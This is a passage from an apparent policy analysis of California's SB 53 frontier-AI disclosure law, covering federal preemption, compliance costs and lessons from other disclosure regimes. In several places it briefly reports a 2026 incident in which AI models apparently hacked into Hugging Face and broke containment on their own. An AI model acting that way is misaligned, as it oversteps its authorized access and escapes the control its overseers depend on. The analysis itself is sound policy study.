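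This could still happen in negotiations over the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 lost its audits in the last weeks before passage, and the RAISE Act lost most of its penalties after it passed. If the FRONTIER Act lost its audits and emergency powers but kept its preemption clause, Congress would replace three state laws with something close to SB 53 and take away the states' power to improve on it.

The Senate's plans are less definite. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Thune was negotiating a bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would make companies design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

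Democrats won a majority in the House in November and take control in January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. The election is an obvious explanation for the change, though safety groups had been pressing her on preemption since June. The House had not voted on the original bill, and any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes has to be reintroduced. If the new Congress passes it, the bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

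### Why a federal ceiling matters more than a state floor

The effects of a federal disclosure law would depend heavily on whether it sets a minimum that states can exceed (a floor) or stops them from requiring more (a ceiling).

If Congress had enacted SB 53's exact text at the start of 2026 and barred states from going further, Illinois could not have required audits, and New York could not have enforced its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. After July, California could not have widened its own definition of an incident, even if OpenAI or the state's legislators wanted it to. The gap would have become national, and only Congress could have closed it. This was Americans for Responsible Innovation's main argument against using SB 53 as a federal standard.

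Suppose, for illustration, that Congress and ten interested states each have an independent 10% chance of closing a particular gap in a given year. Under a floor, the chance that at least one of them closes it is about 69%. Under a ceiling, only Congress can close it, so the chance is 10%. The first figure is too high because legislatures influence each other in practice, but a ceiling still leaves only Congress, which is the slowest of them to act.

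False reassurance would also be harder to correct if every state had the same rules. Californians can now compare SB 53 with the Illinois law and see that theirs doesn't require an audit. Under uniform rules, nobody could point to a stricter American law that companies had managed to follow.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have raised this problem even with its stronger powers. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which many capable models fall below, and let officials raise that threshold but not lower it. States might have been unable to cover smaller models. The bill also barred "new substantive obligations", and it was unclear whether "new" spared existing laws. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause was aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If "new" did spare existing laws, those statutes would have survived, but states could not have improved them.

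Supporters of a federal ceiling argue that companies need one set of rules. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors warned of a "patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The chief economist of CCIA, a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, including those on hiring and chatbots. The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety, because only three states have laws on it and those laws share most of their text.

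A better argument is that the federal government can do things no state can, such as testing models against classified threats. A critic of SB 53 could sensibly accept a ceiling in return for mandatory audits and a power to halt dangerous models, because those would reduce risk more than three disclosure laws do. A ceiling that required only disclosure would give the states nothing in return for the authority they gave up.

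### What SB 53 caused and what the incident caused

Hugging Face made its disclosure on 16 July 2026, which helps to separate the two causes. By then, New York had rewritten the RAISE Act, Illinois had enacted its audit requirements, Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft that borrowed from the state laws, and Anthropic had proposed independent evaluation in June. The wording of the three bills shows SB 53's influence, which weakened New York's law but gave Illinois a text to add to.

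The FRONTIER Act belongs mostly with these earlier developments. Its sponsors spent seven weeks revising the June draft, according to a Trahan press release carried by Capitol Releases, and U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the morning after OpenAI admitted responsibility. That week Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, used the incident to argue for the bill they had already written, saying that such an event "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

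The incident caused OpenAI's August request, which followed directly from the failure of the company's own controls. It also prompted the September letter in which the legislators who wrote the three state laws asked companies to pace development together. In the letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they call the models' behavior "a warning shot to us all" and describe their laws as the strongest enacted "(so far)". They evidently did not think those laws were enough. Other demands would probably have come anyway. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory testing within a day of OpenAI's admission, but he already wanted to slow AI down (Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026)).

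SB 53 affected what people asked for after the incident. Because California had a reporting law, legislators could hold a hearing on why it had not applied, and OpenAI could ask for specific amendments. Without the law, the same pressure might have produced a more ambitious bill or no bill.

Defenders predicted that later laws would use SB 53's definitions, offices and evidence. The definitions have spread to two states and into Congress. The offices are at an early stage. Cal OES receives reports, one of the Carnegie report's writers has moved there, and New York is creating its own office. Evidence from SB 53 has contributed almost nothing so far. Legislators learned about the 2026 incidents from victims, journalists and companies' voluntary statements, and the first official summaries under SB 53 are not due until January 2027.

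## What does compliance cost, and does disclosure change conduct?

Industry critics say that SB 53 makes companies spend time and money and reveal secrets without preventing any accidents. Even a small gain in safety could justify the law if this burden is trivial, but if it is large, the law's modest first-year results count heavily against it.

### Objections made to SB 1047

Some of the best-known complaints about California's AI rules are about provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 lacks. In a May 2024 letter, the software trade group SIIA (2024) and its allies objected that developers would have to make "a positive safety determination" before training a model. A June letter on the website of the International Center for Law and Economics (2024) said that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, or risk criminal and civil liability. SB 53 requires neither,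 and it creates no new liability for harm a model causes.

The veto campaign also made a broader objection that could apply to any law about catastrophic risk. A coalition letter quoted in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* called mass-casualty harms "theoretical" and the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real". This objection was more persuasive in 2024 than it is today, because AI models have since broken into several organizations on their own, although none of those attacks came close to causing mass casualties.

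Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported in September 2025 that companies had stopped warning about liability and start-ups after Senator Wiener replaced liability with disclosure. They complained instead, mostly in private meetings, of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored the bill, concluded that some opponents were "just never going to be happy". But a different bill naturally attracts different objections, and the new ones should be assessed separately.

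### The industry case against SB 53

A policy analyst at the Chamber of Progress objected that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). This is largely accurate. A company could owe up to $1 million for failing to file a document, even if its models had hurt nobody. If its model killed people, it would owe no penalty under SB 53 as long as it had told the truth, followed its framework and reported the deaths on time.

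The paperwork also takes up staff time. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called filing summaries of internal risk every three months "unnecessary", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which mostly praises SB 53, warns that companies may file these summaries even when nothing has changed and bury useful information in "bureaucratic sludge". The people best qualified to write about a model's dangers are often the ones who test for them, so the paperwork may leave them less time for testing.

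Disclosure could also help attackers and competitors. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. The trade groups added that the confidential summaries at Cal OES would need protection from criminals and foreign adversaries. They also argued that a company should not have to justify its redactions.

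Costs could grow as other states pass their own laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Congress that the country risked "a patchwork of confusing and costly parochial AI policies" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose costs far beyond their borders that outweigh the local benefits. OpenAI (2025) said a patchwork could slow innovation "without improving safety".

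OpenAI also feared that a simple duty would grow into a heavy one. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025) warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA, a 1970 law, requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. It looked modest at first, but opponents of new housing learned to block projects by suing over the studies.

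Critics doubt that rules about models can prevent the harms legislators fear. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, argues that the main obstacle to making a biological or chemical weapon is getting the materials, so governments should concentrate on those. He also argues that training a model to behave well is better at preventing accidents than at stopping a determined criminal.

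The comparison with CEQA is weak because SB 53 requires no approval before a release, and only the attorney general can sue over a company's disclosures. A rival or campaign group therefore cannot use the law to delay a model. But the critics were right to expect further duties, since Illinois copied the law and added audits. Rinehart's point about materials applies to weapons, but SB 53 also covers hacking and loss of control, which need no laboratory. The critics' best evidence from the first year is that SB 53 did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face and, according to Cal OES, did not require OpenAI to report it.

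### What compliance costs

The cost figures that critics cite mostly concern other laws. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) says that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems, and that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. It deals with matters such as hiring software and personal data. A small business that does not train frontier models has no duties under SB 53.

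Rinehart's estimate for New York's RAISE Act is closer. In June 2025, when the bill still included outside audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, he asked several leading AI models to read it and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The highest estimate is equivalent to less than one and a half full-time jobs.

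Asking AI models to estimate compliance hours is a weak method, because the models had no time sheets or invoices from companies that had done the work, and their answers varied widely. But official estimates can be poor too. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) shows this with a federal rule proposed under President Biden, which would have required frontier developers to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each, which three trade groups called far too low. When Rinehart asked AI models, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

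Even Rinehart's highest figure for the RAISE Act, 2,810 hours, comes to little money. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California study he cites, those hours would cost about $283,000. At $395 an hour, which he gives as a market rate for contract engineers, they would cost about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

AI companies pay their experts well, and a cautious company might assign many more people than compliance requires, so the table gives a rough estimate of SB 53's cost on more generous assumptions. It counts only staff diverted from other work, at $500,000 each per year including overheads, and adds outside legal fees. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from any company's accounts.

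| Case | Extra staff | Legal fees | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | $250,000 | $1.25 million | 0.25% | 0.006% |
| Middle | 10 | $1 million | $6 million | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| High | 30 | $5 million | $20 million | 4% | 0.1% |

The middle case assumes more people than the eight that California's Department of Justice expected to need to enforce an earlier version of the bill, including its audits. Even the high case would be negligible for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A company that has just passed the revenue threshold would notice a $20 million expense, but it would also be spending far more to train frontier models.

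Delaying a release could cost a company more than compliance staff do. In the earlier example of a company with $20 billion in revenue, releasing a model a week sooner brought in about $3.85 million. Losing that week while lawyers finish the transparency report would cost nearly two-thirds of the middle estimate for a year of compliance. SB 53 imposes no waiting period, so a company can avoid this cost by writing the report while it tests the model.

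The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. A company may therefore pay lawyers to review each promise, which gives it another reason to promise less.

The public also pays a small amount, roughly $2 million a year for enforcement. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported a separate estimate of $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that the same bill authorized, but that expense is unrelated to disclosure.

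### How SB 53 keeps the cost down

Legislators answered many of the industry's complaints in the design of the law, usually by accepting less information.

The revenue threshold spares small developers most of the compliance work. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to this exemption, while OpenAI had asked for one. Covering small developers fully would close a safety gap but would impose the same fixed costs on companies with much less money.

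A company can include its transparency report in the system card it already publishes, which may save most of the cost of a new document. But system cards follow no common format, so outsiders struggle to compare them.

The right to redact addresses much of the complaint about trade secrets. Cal OES holds summaries that could still leak, but they would be less useful to a thief than the company's own files.

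If Cal OES designates an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting, developers will not have to report the same incident under both state and federal rules. OpenAI's Lehane had asked for much more. He wanted California to treat developers as compliant with all state requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer reported that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suspected the real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". The clause legislators adopted saves companies little while there is no comprehensive federal AI law.

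The patchwork is also smaller than critics feared. The GW Regulatory Studies Center considers the three state laws one coherent system. New York's amended law uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) lists the main differences, such as New York's registration requirement for developers and its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A company can meet both states' deadlines by working to the shorter one. It still has to file in several places and watch for further changes, and the cost would rise if ten more states wrote their own definitions.

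OpenAI's later position suggests that it finds these duties tolerable. In June 2026, less than ten months after the CEQA letter, it proposed writing the main requirements of the three state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). It wanted Congress to preempt the states in return, so it may have accepted some duties it disliked to get a single set of rules. But it would hardly have proposed national duties that it found crippling.

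### What the law adds to voluntary practice

Anthropic's remark that SB 53 would formalize existing practice helps to show that complying with the law costs little, but critics can reply that the law cannot have made companies much safer if they already did what it requires. If it does make them do a great deal more, complying must cost more than Anthropic suggests.

The legislature acknowledged the same overlap, finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks but that not all developers reported enough. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset for testing AI on legal rules, reproduces these findings. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the heaviest state proposals failed while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

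SB 53 can avoid the dilemma if its costs and benefits fall on different companies or in different years. A careful company pays little to comply because it already publishes a framework. The benefit would come from careless companies that start publishing and from careful ones that keep publishing when they would otherwise have stopped.

Twenty companies eventually joined the voluntary 2024 Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks, but only twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). However, SB 53 applies to few of the others. The four companies that the Future of Life Institute found without a framework in July 2026 are all based in China or Europe, and SB 53 would cover them only if they had trained a model above the computing threshold.

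Among the large American developers, xAI had the most room to improve. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited it with setting numerical danger thresholds but criticized its framework for not specifying what safeguards would follow if a model crossed one. Seven months later, the institute still found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. SB 53 had been in force for five months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The law requires xAI to describe its approach to safeguards, but that had not been enough to fix the framework's most important defect.

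Anthropic warned that without SB 53, competition could lead companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The warning is worth taking seriously because, as *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) notes, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on their openness, found that transparency declined after an initial improvement. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer cannot stop publishing altogether, but it may still promise less in what it publishes.

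Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Of the changes he found, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the important changes, the company's own account of the revision did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. These accounts were unclear about 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

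An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no one else coded them independently. The study also covers revisions from before SB 53, so it does not measure the law's effect. But it does show a weakness in the law's wording. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list what changed. A company could therefore explain why it had "streamlined" its framework without mentioning the promise it dropped. Zhu proposes requiring a list, which would cost almost nothing because the company already knows what it edited.

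Zhu also found the clearest example of a developer publishing something to meet the law. Anthropic's compliance framework includes an itemized list of changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In the framework, Anthropic promises to publish changes and justifications within 30 days, in nearly the same words as SB 53. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders cannot check the list against them. xAI published no account of any of the four revisions Zhu identified. This omission would violate SB 53 only if xAI made a material change after the law took effect and failed to justify it.

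Meta may be another example. According to Transformer, it was the main frontier developer that had not signed the European code of practice, so California's SB 53 could have put more new pressure on it than on its competitors. Meta's framework became more detailed between the Future of Life Institute's two editions, but SB 53 may not be the reason, because European law applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code. For the companies that did sign, SB 53 mainly adds public access to the framework, which the European code does not require them to publish in full.

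### What disclosure laws did in other fields

Disclosure has changed conduct in some industries but had little effect in others. The cases below differ in how easy the information was to use and whether anyone checked it.

**Restaurant hygiene.** In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade in the window after each health inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

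The health result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reexamined it with better data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. So even a simple grade from a public inspector may change scores and spending without making people measurably healthier.

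After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories above a certain size must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. The law that created the inventory does not limit those releases, but reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and the late 1990s.

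Investors were one source of pressure. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than their competitors did.

Some of the reported decline in pollution had other causes, including stricter pollution laws, and some may not have happened. Factories report their own figures, which are often estimates. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these figures with air monitor readings and found that the monitors did not always show the large reductions that factories reported.

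**Forced labor.** California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 is the closest model for SB 53. It requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose "to what extent, if any" they act against slavery and trafficking among their suppliers. A company that does nothing can comply by saying so. The attorney general can ask a court to order a company to publish, but the act sets no fine.

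Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 required large businesses to publish a yearly statement of the steps they had taken against modern slavery, but let them state that they had taken none. An official independent review in 2019 estimated that over a third of eligible businesses were not complying, and blamed weak enforcement and confusion about the duty. Shoppers could do little with the statements because they followed no common measure and nobody had to check them.

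Disclosing a conflict of interest can make conduct worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar more closely gave them suggestions. When the advisers' pay depended on the volunteers' accuracy, the average suggestion was about $16. It rose to about $20 when advisers earned more if the volunteers guessed high and the volunteers did not know this. When the advisers had to disclose this incentive, the average rose to about $24.

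The volunteers discounted the advice by about $2 more after the disclosure, which was not enough to offset the extra $4. The researchers suggested that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that others felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

An AI company could reason similarly that once it has disclosed a risk, customers have accepted it. But the experiment is only loosely comparable to SB 53. The advisers faced no penalty for misleading anyone and had no reputation to protect, while an AI company has to consider both. The volunteers also heard the disclosure directly, but most people will never read a framework. The AI policy writer Dean Ball told Transformer he doubted that disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies more. If he is right, false reassurance is a greater danger among customers and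 officials who rely on the documents than among the general public.

### Which conditions for success SB 53 meets

These cases suggest that disclosure works best when it provides a simple standard measure, reaches people who can act on it, and comes with outside inspection. The table compares SB 53 with the other laws.

| Law | Simple standard measure | People who can act on it | Outside inspection |
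|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | Yes, a letter | Yes, diners | Yes, by the county |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, pounds of each chemical | Yes, investors, neighbors and officials | Limited |
| Supply-chain and slavery statements | No | Few | None required |
| SB 53 | No | Some | None required |

SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and danger thresholds, so readers can't use the reports to rank two models the way diners can rank restaurants by letter grade. A single safety grade would be easy to read but might be dangerous now, because researchers don't agree on how to measure the risk that a model will escape control. If a state gave an A to a model with an undetected flaw, the grade would create more false reassurance than a confusing report does. It would be safer to publish a standard set of narrower results, such as how often each model's safeguards fail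 on an agreed list of requests.

SB 53 partly meets the condition about users. Large business customers, investors and government buyers can read a system card and choose another supplier, and legislators can use it to write a better law. But a diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects their own health, while most of the people a catastrophic AI failure could kill are not the developer's customers. A business might sensibly buy a cheap, capable model even if the model slightly raised the risk of a disaster for everyone, because the business would bear only a tiny share of that risk.

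SB 53 is no better than the supply-chain laws at providing for inspection, but it improves on them by fining companies that lie or break their own plans. It also covers so few companies that a small watchdog group can read every framework, which would be impossible with thousands of supplier statements. The Illinois audits should add some inspection from 2028, though only of compliance.

A standard measure would be the cheapest of the three conditions to add. Companies already test their models and publish results, so reporting a few of those results in a common form would require little more than some additional testing. Cal OES has no power to require this, so the legislature would have to.
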